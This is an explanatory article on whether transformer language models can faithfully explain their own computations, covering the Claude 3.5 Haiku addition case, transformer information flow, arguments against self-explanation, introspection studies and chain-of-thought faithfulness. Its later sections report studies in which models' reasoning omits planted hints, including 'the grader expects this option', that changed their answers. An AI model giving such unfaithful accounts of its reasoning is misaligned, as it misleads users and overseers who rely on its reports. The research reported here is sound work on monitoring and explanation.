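# Whether Transformer Language Models Can Faithfully Explain Themselves

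## The question, and a model that adds one way and describes another

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Almost all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A user can ask such a model why it gave an answer, and it will reply in fluent prose. A self-explanation is text a model generates about how or why it produced an output, either before or after the output itself. People who use language models in medicine or audit them for safety would like to rely on self-explanations. The reliability of these explanations depends on whether they describe the computation that produced the answer or only resemble the explanations that people write. Some critics hold that a transformer can never describe that computation, because it only predicts the next piece of text.

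In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word. The model answered 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. The researchers had also traced the computation inside the network and found that it used a different method.

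### Two routes to 95

The network works out the sum's approximate size and its last digit in parallel. One route detects that one number is near 36 and the other near 60, and produces a total near 92. The other route detects that the numbers end in 6 and 9, so the total must end in 5. Combining these results gives 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This procedure doesn't carry the 1, because the rough total already accounts for the tens. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on method, also describes a third parallel route of intermediate precision.

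The last-digit route works like a memorised table. One internal unit responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and it pushes the output towards a final digit of 5. Lindsey and colleagues found the same unit active in texts that contain no visible sum. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the network has to predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the unit with its counterpart for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

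These findings come from attribution graphs. Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million units called "features", which are rarely active and often represent a recognisable concept, such as "ends in 6". For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They drew the result as a graph, with features as nodes and contributions as arrows, and kept only the strongest paths.

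Such a graph describes the substitute, so it supplies hypotheses about the real model, which Ameisen and colleagues tested by suppressing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the feature for "ends in 6", the size route stayed mostly intact and the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the network had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92, and they warn against reading much into the exact figures. Suppressing the size features of the two numbers disrupted the size route but did not affect the last-digit route.

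Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they publish are successes. Even in those, the graph captures only a fraction of what the network does, so a carry might have taken place in the part it missed. Work on another model makes this possibility worth considering. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found that simple classifiers could read carry values off the internal activity of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, but changing that activity rarely changed the sums in the right way. A method that learns which part of the internal state to swap between two problems produced the answer implied by the altered carry in 1 of 64 test pairs at an early stage of the model's post-training, and in 8 of 64 at the final stage. A cruder replacement never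 produced it. Either the network does not use the carry information it holds, or the interventions missed the place where it does. Dalton calls the mechanistic results of Lindsey and colleagues suggestive, not definitive.

Even with that caution, Claude's explanation fits the evidence poorly. It omitted the two routes that the interventions support and included a step for which the graph gave no evidence. Lindsey and colleagues also recomputed the graph for the conversation in which Claude gave its explanation and found the same features active, so the mismatch can't be explained by the model adding differently when it was chatting.

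### What happens inside a transformer

To see what Claude could have known about its own addition, one needs the basic parts of the network. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. At each token's position it keeps a long list of numbers, a vector called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes this vector as a shared memory that every layer of the network reads from and writes to. At the start it holds little more than the identity of the token. Each layer then adds to it, and Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025), in *Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?*, write the update for position *k* at layer *ℓ* as

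$$h_k^{\ell} = h_k^{\ell-1} + a_k^{\ell} + m_k^{\ell}$$

Here *h* is the residual stream, *a* is the contribution of attention, and *m* is the contribution of a multi-layer perceptron, a block of neurons. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, while the perceptron processes information already at the current position. Because 36 and 59 are at different positions in the sum, attention has to carry information about both to the last position before the answer, where the features for "6 plus 9" and "near 92" can then form.

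After the final layer, a fixed matrix turns the vector at that last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. A sampling step picks one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model runs again. Each run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The numbers the network computes during a forward pass are its activations, while its weights stay fixed once training ends. Because the researchers had asked for a one-word answer, Claude could not write out any working and had to do the sum in its activations.

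At every layer, attention computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) gives the intuition that the query represents the information a token needs, the key represents what it offers, and the value represents the content it contributes. The network compares the current query with the keys of all positions so far, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. It stores past keys and values in the key-value cache to avoid computing them again.

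This store matters a great deal for self-explanation because it holds more than the printed word. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) describes keys and values as projections of the internal vector at each layer. When Claude wrote that it had carried the 1, the network could therefore read both the text "95" and states left over from the position where it had worked out the sum. But attention at a given layer reads what earlier positions held on entering that layer, so anything that first forms in the final layer reaches later positions only through the sampled token.

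### Faithful, plausible and grounded

Claude's explanation was convincing but false, or, in the terms used in the research literature, plausible but not faithful. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader or agrees with how people reason, and faithful if it is true of the computation or decision rule that produced the output. Most authors take their definition of faithfulness from a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, which defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. In *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues point out that a model may give a wrong answer and still explain faithfully how it reached it. For example, a model that forgot a carry and answered 85 would be explaining itself faithfully if it reported the omission. They also cite studies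 in which people found self-explanations persuasive even though the answers were wrong, so a reader's confidence is poor evidence of faithfulness.

Faithfulness is difficult to measure because there is usually no ground truth to check the explanation against, a problem that *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) identifies as the central obstacle. The addition case is valuable because it partly removes this obstacle. The attribution graph describes the computation without relying on what the model wrote about it.

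An explanation can be true by luck. Suppose another model did add column by column, but reported carrying the 1 only because people write that when they explain sums. The report would be accurate, but the model would have written the same thing if it had added the way Claude does. To exclude such cases, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also requires a report to be grounded. A report is grounded if the thing it describes causes it, so that a change in that thing would change the report. The paper's example of an ungrounded report is a model correctly calling itself a transformer because it learned the phrase in training. An experimenter can test for grounding only by altering the internal state and checking whether the report changes accordingly.

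### Mechanism and decision rule

"Why did you answer that?" can be a question about the steps inside the network or about how the answer depends on the input. An explanation of the mechanism answers the first question, as in "these features combined and raised the probability of that token". An explanation of the decision rule answers the second, as in "I would have answered otherwise without this clue". Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same distinction when they classify self-descriptions. A statement about which inputs activate a feature describes internal mechanisms, while a statement that the model would refuse one request but not another describes behaviour.

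A decision rule can be tested without examining the network's internals. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) asked the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, whether a candidate with a biology degree suited a senior software engineering post. It answered no. Asked to change that answer to yes by editing at most five words of the résumé, the model changed the degree to computer science. When given the edited résumé in a new session, without access to the earlier exchange, it answered yes, so it had correctly identified something its decision depended on. The method gave mixed results overall. For this model, explanations by edit worked only on the sentiment of film reviews, while lists of the most important words worked only on two other tasks.

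Bhan and colleagues object that such behavioural tests don't examine the model's internal process, and so don't meet the definition of faithfulness that most of the field accepts. Madsen and colleagues themselves note that a model might pass with no knowledge of itself. If it imitates human judgement well enough both when it rates résumés and when it edits them, its edits will agree with its ratings. The explanation would then be true of the decision rule, even if it wasn't based on any information about the model's own workings.

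*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), by contrast, argues that critics who say language models "cannot explain themselves" confuse explaining with tracing a mechanism. People who explain a remark do not report the firing of their neurons either; they give reasons which, if true, would make the remark make sense. The comparison is a fair warning against asking too much, but such reasons are only plausible until somebody checks them. It also does not answer the criticism of Claude's reply, because Claude gave no reason for believing that the sum is 95 and instead listed steps, which it presented as steps it had taken.

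The addition case also shows that a model that is wrong about its mechanism may still be right about its decision rule. Carrying the 1 and combining a rough total with a last digit give the same answer to every sum that both methods get right, so comparing correct answers could not have shown that Claude's account was false. Showing that required looking inside the network. But Claude could well have been right if it had written that changing the second number to 58 would change its answer to 94.

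### Three claims about next-token prediction

The argument that next-token prediction rules out self-explanation treats three claims as one, though each predicts something different. The claims concern how the model produces its output, what its training rewards, and what information its architecture lets through.

The output claim is that emitting one token at a time prevents a system from giving a true account of its own computation. If so, no prompt or training could get a faithful and grounded explanation from any model that generates text this way. Part of the claim's appeal comes from the mistaken idea that such a model considers only the next word. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet and found that features for candidate rhymes, including "rabbit", were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they planted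 a different word there in a sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the planted word in 70% of cases. A model that writes word by word can evidently have internal states that concern words much further on. These results don't show whether it can report those states.

The training claim is that nothing in a model's training rewards a true explanation over a merely plausible one. Pres and colleagues put the point formally. Supervised training adjusts the weights *θ* to maximise

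$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

which is the total log-probability that the model gives to each desired output *y* for its input *x* in a dataset *D*. Reinforcement learning puts a reward for each output in place of the log-probability. Either way every output earns its score alone, and no term compares what a model writes about its behaviour with the behaviour itself. A sentence about carrying the 1 scores well if people write such sentences, however the network happens to add.

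According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learned to explain sums by simulating the explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through direct pressure to get the answer right, so the two processes did not need to agree. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says only that this "may" explain the mismatch. The account is credible, but the addition experiment did not test it, since that would require changing the training and asking the model again. Faithfulness could also arise under an objective that does not reward it. Pres and colleagues allow that consistency between a model's outputs may emerge at scale from objectives that do not target it. If training is the cause of the mismatch, self-explanations should improve once training compares them with the facts.

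The wiring claim is that information about the computation never reaches the place where the model writes its explanation. Advait Sarkar argued in 2024 that a model's explanations come from the same process as its answers, with no access to information about that process, and Herrewijnen and colleagues repeated the argument in July 2026. The strongest version of the claim conflicts with the key-value cache, which lets later positions read earlier internal states. The cache doesn't rule out a narrower version, in which the information is available but not in a form the network can put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) estimates that under a tenth of Claude's internal activity is readily reportable. Where the wiring does cut information off, further training of the same network would not help, so the design would have to change.

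We would expect Claude's false story about carrying the 1 under any of the three claims, so it cannot decide between them. It is also only one explanation of one sum, from a lightweight model released in October 2024, and the same model might describe other computations correctly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* points out that a model that invents some reports may still give genuine ones at other times. A single faithful and grounded report from an ordinary transformer would refute the output claim. If the model gave such a report only after training that rewarded them, the training claim could still be true, and the wiring claim would hold at most for computations that no amount of training could teach a model to describe.

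## The argument that a next-token predictor cannot explain itself

The wiring claim has a short and explicit defence in Sarkar's *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024), a workshop paper about what happens when a user asks a model to explain something it has just written. In numbered steps, the argument is this:

1. Producing the explanation is another execution of the model, a further series of next-token predictions.
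2. A true explanation of the mechanism would have to refer to the activations, weights or training data that were involved in producing the output.
3. The run that writes the explanation has no access to these facts.
4. So the explanation cannot reflect them, "accurately or otherwise".

Sarkar proposes the word "exoplanation" for such text, because it comes from outside the process it appears to describe. Sarkar thinks this is true even when one prompt asks for both the answer and the explanation, as in "What is the capital of France? Explain your answer". The request may change how the model words its answer, and the answer may change the explanation, but the explanation is still not based on the mechanism. Sarkar is worried about the practical consequences, and cites the New York lawyers who filed a brief with court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to check the cases by asking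 ChatGPT whether they were real, and it said they were.

In the access step, Sarkar claims that if the information is not accessible to the model, the explanation cannot reflect it. Few people would dispute this, but the paper offers little reason to think the information is inaccessible, beyond observing that an explanation is another run of the model. Even if every premise were true, the argument would show only that the explanation is not grounded in the computation. A model without any access to its computation could still describe it correctly by luck, and Sarkar allows that exoplanations may be correct.

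### Another run, but not a fresh start

A model runs again to write its explanation, but it also runs again for each token of its answer after the first, and that doesn't make the end of a sentence independent of how the network processed the beginning. *information flow in transformers*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, gives the example of a model continuing "Fido is a". The model could not predict "dog" from the word "a" alone, so it also reads the key-value cache, which holds results from processing the earlier words. The run that writes an explanation can likewise read what earlier runs in the same conversation left in the cache.

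Producing the explanation one token at a time also makes no difference. A computer can print the contents of its memory accurately even though it prints them one character at a time. Producing output in small pieces limits how quickly information leaves a system, but it doesn't determine which information the output depends on.

### Which facts a true explanation needs

A model might access its activations, weights and training data in very different ways, and a true explanation rarely needs all three. Explaining how Claude reached 95 requires knowing that one route estimated the size of the sum while another found its last digit, which are facts about activations. The network has these routes because of its weights and training, but a user who asks how Claude did the sum is not usually asking why the routes exist.

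Some explanations need none of the three. Sarkar counts LIME, a method from 2016, among the explanations that properly describe a mechanism. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results to show which parts of the input mattered most. It does not use the model's weights or activations. If its results count as explanations, so should a model's true statement that it would have answered differently without a certain word. Sarkar mentions a 2023 study in which models' own accounts of the important parts of an input did about as well as LIME, but gives more weight to studies in which self-explanations failed.

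A defender of the argument can reply that LIME runs experiments on the model, so its explanations would change if the model changed, whereas a self-explanation might come from general knowledge of how people answer such questions. This is fair, but it moves the dispute from what an explanation mentions to what causes it, and so back to whether the model has access to its own computation.

Some defenders of language models also accept the access premise. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* argues that models give genuine explanations in the form of reasons, but holds that a model later justifying its output has as little access to the forward pass that produced it as a person has to the mechanism of their brain. For transformers, this is a claim about the architecture that can be checked.

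### What a later token can read

Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, pointed out that each layer of a transformer can use past representations only from the layers below it. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, describe two channels between positions. Attention provides one of them:

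$$h_i^{\ell} \to h_j^{\ell+1} \quad (i \le j)$$

The other goes through the printed token:

$$h_i^{L} \to p_i \to x_{i+1} \to h_{i+1}^{0}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at position *i* after layer *ℓ*, *L* is the number of layers, $p_i$ is the next-token distribution, and $x_{i+1}$ is the sampled token. Attention lets layer *ℓ* + 1 at a later position read what layer *ℓ* produced at an earlier one. Layers add to the residual stream rather than replace it, so layers above *ℓ* + 1 can usually read that output too. Only the sampled token can carry information from a higher layer to a lower one.

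Suppose a model has 40 layers and, at the last position before the answer, layer 30 finishes computing that the sum ends in 5. When the model later writes its explanation, only layers 31 to 40 at the new position can read this result. That leaves ten layers to find the result, connect it with the user's question and choose a word for it. If layer 10 had finished the computation, thirty layers would remain. Only layer 40 can read what layer 39 adds, and no layer can read what layer 40 adds, so layer 40's output reaches later positions only through the sampled token.

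The lower layers could recompute the last digit from 36 and 59, which are still in the text. But the model would then be describing the new calculation, and its description would be accurate for the original only if both used the same method.

A longer explanation does not in itself provide more layers. Layer 31 can pick up the result at one position and layer 32 can read it at the next, but each step uses up a layer, so at most ten layers can work on the result however many positions follow. Writing a token that depends on the result does help, because that token enters at the bottom of the network and all forty layers can work on it. Tirosh and colleagues put the capacity of this channel at no more than log₂ 100,000 bits per token, or about 17, for a vocabulary of 100,000. A hundred tokens could thus return up to about 1,700 bits to the lowest layer, although text that also has to read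 as normal English would carry much less.

nostalgebraist describes the resulting trade-off. Early layers store weak data, because little computation has gone into it, but the network has plenty of time left to process it. Late layers store strong data and leave little time. This is awkward for self-explanation, since someone who asks why a model reached a decision presumably wants to hear about the later results.

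There is evidence that models do run out of layers. Tirosh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Biran and colleagues of questions that need two steps, such as identifying a book's author and then the author's birthplace. Sometimes a model completed the first step too late for its remaining layers to complete the second. Feeding the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of these failures. Reporting a late result is plausibly a similar task, since the model has to retrieve the result and then name it.

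According to nostalgebraist, the restriction exists because of how developers train transformers. During training, the network processes all the positions of a text together, one layer at a time, which makes good use of the hardware. If layer 1 at one position could read layer 40 at the position before, it would have to wait for that position to finish, and training could no longer run in parallel. The restriction is not a consequence of predicting tokens, since Fan and colleagues built a transformer without it that still generates one token at a time.

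Sarkar's access premise is therefore false for the activations of most layers, as long as the explanation is in the same conversation as the answer. It holds for the final layer, except for what the token reveals. The network can access activations from just below the final layer, but it has few layers left in which to use them. Access is also selective, because later layers receive only the information that the attention heads, which read in parallel within each layer, have been trained to retrieve.

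### Counting the routes

The writer known as Janus has used this wiring to argue that models could introspect. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a post about experiments on open models, reports that one experiment gave a model a summary of Janus's post to read. The argument includes a count of the routes by which an earlier state can influence a later one. Information that has to climb *n* layers and move *m* positions to the right can make these moves in any order, so the number of routes is

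$$C(m+n,\,n) = \frac{(m+n)!}{m!\,n!}$$

With one layer to climb and two positions to cross, there are three routes, because the climb can come before, between or after the two moves to the right. With thirty layers and twenty positions, there are about 47 trillion. With forty layers and 2,000 positions, there are more than 10⁸⁴, which exceeds the usual estimate of 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

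The count shows that more than the printed text links an answer to its explanation, but it is not evidence that a model uses the other links. The formula contains only numbers of layers and positions, so it gives the same result for a network with random weights, which cannot explain anything. Training determines what travels along a route, and most routes may carry nothing useful for an explanation. The routes also share the same residual streams, whose width limits how much they can carry in total. All of them lead to higher layers, so none can bring a result from layer 30 back to layer 20. Only experiments can settle whether models use these links. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that the open model Qwen-32B could detect concepts that had been planted in its earlier context and that it could not have learned from the text.

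### Weights, training data and other conversations

Sarkar's premise does hold for weights. A network multiplies its activations by its weights, but no operation copies the weights themselves into the residual stream, where later layers could use them to produce a description. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds no established evidence that deployed models have access to their own weights, and adds that the weights are orders of magnitude larger than a model's context window. A user could paste a few weights into the conversation, but the model would process them like any other numbers.

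A model cannot consult its training data either, for a similar reason. The network keeps no record of which document taught it what, so if a user asks where it learned to add in this way, it can only guess. Weights and training can still shape a self-description that doesn't mention them. Training that makes a model cautious might also make it describe itself as "cautious" when a user asks what it is like. The description would be true of the model's decision rule, even though the model had not read its weights.

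A model also cannot access activations from another conversation, because each cache belongs to a specific text. If someone copies the answer "95" into a new conversation and asks how Claude got it, the network has no states from the original sum.

Cached states, however, depend only on the tokens and the weights. A system that has deleted its cache can rebuild it, apart from small rounding differences, by running the whole original conversation through the same network again, token for token. If the new conversation contains only the answer, or has other text in front of it, the states will differ.

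A critic could turn this point against the reply from wiring. If everything in the cache follows from the text, the model seems to have no information beyond the text, and its explanation is one more reading of the transcript. But the cached states follow from the text together with the weights, and a model with different weights would compute different states. A person who has only the transcript can't tell which features were active just before "95", just as someone who has read a set of axioms may not see a theorem that follows from them. The critic can fairly conclude that an outside observer with a copy of the network could obtain the same information by running it, so the model's access would be real but not exclusive.

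For most purposes, a report about a rebuilt state is also grounded in the original state, because any change to the text or the weights that would have altered the original would alter the copy too. This does not hold when an experimenter changes an activation by hand during the first run. Rebuilding the cache from the tokens would erase that change, so the model could report it only by reading the original cache or by detecting signs of it in the text.

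### The random draw

Suppose the network gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B a probability of 0.4. The sampling step draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks A if the number is below 0.6, and B otherwise. This number never enters the network. If the system repeated the draw a thousand times from the same state, it would pick B about 400 times. Later positions have access to the chosen token, A, and to much of what made the network favour it. But nothing inside the network explains why A was picked on this occasion, because every activation before the draw would have been the same if B had been picked.

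The model could still explain this choice faithfully by describing what made A more probable than B and adding that B could easily have been sampled instead. An explanation that presented A as inevitable would be false, even if it described those influences well. The model might also be vague about the 0.6 probability, since the exact probabilities are computed only after the last layer.

This limit applies to anyone who tries to explain the output. Even a researcher with a complete record of the activations could not explain why a particular token was drawn without knowing the random number. The limit disappears if a developer sets the system to always pick the most probable token.

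### Whether explaining oneself leads to a regress

Another objection is logical. If a model had to explain everything it does, it would also have to explain the computation that writes the explanation, then the computation that writes that second explanation, and so on without end. Zhang and colleagues come close to requiring this when they hold that true introspection demands unbounded recursion, in which a system models its own self-modelling to any depth.

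Users normally ask for much less than that. Someone who asks how Claude reached 95 is asking about a computation that has already finished. Describing it takes a second computation, which the user may also ask about, but the description can be true even if nobody ever describes the second computation.

An explanation may also be selective, as the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues are. If Claude had written that it estimated the size of the sum and worked out the last digit separately, it would have left out the route of intermediate precision and many features, but the explanation would still have been faithful at the level of detail the user wanted. However, an explanation can't leave out something that would change the answer to the user's question or add steps that never happened. Carrying the 1 belongs to a different procedure from the one found in Claude, so mentioning it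 was not a simplification. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* suggests that explanations can stop because they end in background knowledge that people share.

Even complete self-simulation involves no contradiction, provided that it has a time limit. Zhang and colleagues show this with a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. Let *f* be any procedure that turns programs into programs and always finishes. Then there is a program *e* that behaves exactly like the program *f* makes out of it:

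$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}$$

If *f* turns any program into a simulation of that program for at most *T* steps, the theorem yields a program that simulates itself for at most *T* steps. Zhang and colleagues include the limit because without it the simulation might never finish, and the theorem would not apply.

The theorem proves that such a program exists, but, as Zhang and colleagues stress, it does not prove that a language model is one. Their construction works from a full description of the program, and a transformer has no such description of its weights. A single forward pass also allows only a limited number of sequential steps. These are good reasons to doubt that a present model could simulate itself completely, but they have little bearing on whether it could accurately explain in two sentences how it computed a sum.

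### Why training might never produce the ability

Even if a transformer's architecture allows self-explanation, a model may not learn it. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the network learns to predict text written by people and sometimes by other models. Knowing about engineers helps it predict what an engineer will write next. It is much less clear why inspecting its own activations would help, since the engineer's brain works differently. Developers then reward replies that people prefer, but raters cannot see whether an explanation matches the activations. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. There it helps to notice that an approach has failed, but a model can often do this by rereading its own text as it would read anyone else's.

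Training may even discourage true reports. A network that put a high probability on an accurate account of its own two routes would be bad at predicting the many texts that describe carrying, so training would lower that probability.

Modest self-descriptions have the same weakness. Sarkar recommends that a product asked for an explanation should reply, in part, "as a language model, I am incapable of explaining my own behaviour". A model trained to write this would do so whether or not it was true, so the disclaimer would be as ungrounded as the explanations it replaces.

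A model that learned to report one kind of internal state might not be able to report others. For example, attention heads that learned to retrieve signs of uncertainty would not necessarily retrieve the steps of an addition. The word "I" in pretraining text also almost always refers to somebody other than the network, so a network that could inspect itself might never connect what it found with the "I" in the assistant responses it generates.

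These arguments all concern the training objective, not the architecture. They also depend on nobody having found a way that introspection helps during training, and one may exist. The essay *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience* suggests that training a model to have a certain character, behave safely and act as an agent may reward abilities that resemble introspection.

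The experimental evidence is mixed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that the ability to detect a planted concept emerges from post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour better replies over worse ones, can produce this ability, whereas standard supervised fine-tuning does not. This supports the sceptics' view of pretraining, but it also means that a model can learn to report an internal state accurately from an objective that does not include such reports.

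*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes a different ability that appeared after supervised fine-tuning. The experimenters used 500 questions to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to put arbitrary labels from a set of 50 in the first or second position of its replies. The model could then name the right labels when asked questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", which its training had not included. But it could answer only with one of the 50 labels, and training a model to produce a label may make that label more likely in any reply. The model could therefore have named the right labels without inspecting anything. Neither experiment tested whether a model can report the steps of a calculation, which is where Claude's account of its sum went wrong.

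## Reasoning written out before the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku described its addition after it had answered, so the description could not affect the answer. A model can also write out its reasoning before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought, and developers now train many models to do this at length. The model uses this text as input when it produces the answer, so the text can be part of the computation as well as an account of it.

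The evidence on whether a chain of thought is faithful seems mixed. In one group of experiments, a planted hint changes a model's answer, but the chain of thought often doesn't mention it. On some tasks, though, a transformer provably cannot do well unless it carries out the computation in its chain of thought.

### Hints that change the answer

The hint experiments go back to a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, described in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Turpin and colleagues rearranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

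Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used plainer hints in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), such as a claim in the prompt that a Stanford professor favours option A. They asked each question with and without the hint. When the answer changed to the hinted option, they checked whether the chain acknowledged the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left the hint out tended to be longer than the others, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions.

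Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions, and made every hint point to a wrong option. Hints in words changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the chain openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with a model's size. It varied with the kind of hint, and also with the method of judging:

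| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, by the Claude judge | Acknowledged, by keyword search and a panel of models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
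| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The second method counted any chain that contained a phrase such as "professor believes", so a chain could pass by repeating the hint without relying on it. Such rates are therefore poor measures of a fixed property of a model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in the earlier study. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and broader judging. Even the best model left out the hint in about a tenth of cases.

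People who read only the final reply learn less than those who also read the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final reply in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, but the prompts asked the models only to select an option, so they had little reason to mention the hint in a short reply.

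### Omission and falsehood

What a chain says may be true even if it leaves something out. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments count incompleteness as unfaithfulness, since no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. They sampled many chains for the same question and found that, with the professor hint, the chance of at least one chain in 16 mentioning it was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, but below 50% for two Llama models. When the hint came as metadata or as black squares beside an option, extra samples made little difference for any of the three models. Gemma can evidently state the professor's influence, but someone who has only a chain that omits it can't learn about it from that chain.

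Zaman and Srivastava also measured whether chains that never name the hint still pass on its effect. Let *x* be the question without the hint, *c* the chain the model writes for it, and $c_h$ the chain it writes when the hint is present. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the effect that travels through the chain is

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\,\right]$$

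The researchers moved the chain of reasoning written under the hint to the question without the hint, and recorded how much the answer's probability changed. If the chain had no effect on the answer, the probability would not change. With the professor hint, it changed in every combination of model and task in their main experiment. A chain can therefore help cause the answer without mentioning the hint that shaped it. However, the language model that sorted the chains identified only 31% of those that mentioned the hint, so some of the chains it classified as not mentioning the hint may have done so.

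### What one forward pass can compute

A forward pass through 40 layers performs 40 successive rounds of computation, regardless of the prompt's length. A longer prompt adds positions, but the network processes them in parallel, so it can't perform a longer series of dependent steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) therefore treats the number of layers as constant while the input grows, and compares transformers with circuits built from simple logic gates.

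The relevant class of circuits is $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Its circuits have a fixed depth however long the input is, and their number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, and each may read any number of inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that these circuits can compute anything a forward pass can, provided that the precision of the network's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Majority gates can count, so these circuits can multiply, sort and add long lists of numbers, which is much more than Claude's two-digit sum requires.

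Long series of steps whose order matters are another matter. Take five cards in a row, A B C D E, and two instructions. Instruction P moves the first card to second place, the second to third and the third to first. Instruction Q does the same with the third, fourth and fifth places. The sequence P, Q, Q, P gives

$$ABCDE \to CABDE \to CAEBD \to CADEB \to DCAEB$$

The sequence P, P, Q, Q has the same instructions in a different order and ends in BCDEA, so counting the instructions is not enough. Moves like these can produce 60 arrangements, and the 60 rearrangements that produce them form a group called $A_5$. The minute hand of a clock also has 60 positions, but if each instruction moves it forward by some number of minutes, only the total matters, and a network can add the minutes in parallel.

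The card problem is easy if the model writes down the arrangement after each instruction. The written token becomes input to the next forward pass, which then has to apply only one more move. A single token can record the arrangement, because picking out one of 60 arrangements takes about 6 bits and a token can carry about 17. A network can learn to do four moves in one pass without writing anything. But if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, every network will fail to do it in one pass once the list of moves is long enough.

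### The ceiling of a task

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) turns this limit into bounds on trained models, regardless of training method. It defines the ceiling of a task, $\mathrm{shallow}_n(d,s)$, as the best accuracy that any circuit with $\mathsf{TC}^0$ gates, depth *d* and at most $n^s$ gates can reach on inputs of length *n*. Assuming the still unproved conjecture, the ceiling for long lists of moves drawn at random from the 60 rearrangements is barely above 1/60, the accuracy of guessing. If the network's numbers have a fixed precision, a similar bound holds without any conjecture for a simpler task, deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

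Their Necessity theorem concerns a model π that writes its chain and then has it replaced by text that does not depend on what it wrote, such as filler or a repeat of the question. The answer now comes from a fixed number of passes, so its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling:

$$\mathrm{succ}_n(\pi^{\Phi}) \le \mathrm{shallow}_n(d,s)$$

Here $\mathrm{succ}_n$ is accuracy and Φ is the replacement. On a long card problem, the model would do no better than guess.

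The Depth theorem is about how such a chain can come into being. Suppose a shallow circuit tries to imitate the model's chains, and let $\eta_n$ be the average distance between the two distributions of chains, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. Then

$$\mathrm{succ}_n(\pi) - \mathrm{shallow}_n(d,s) \le \eta_n$$

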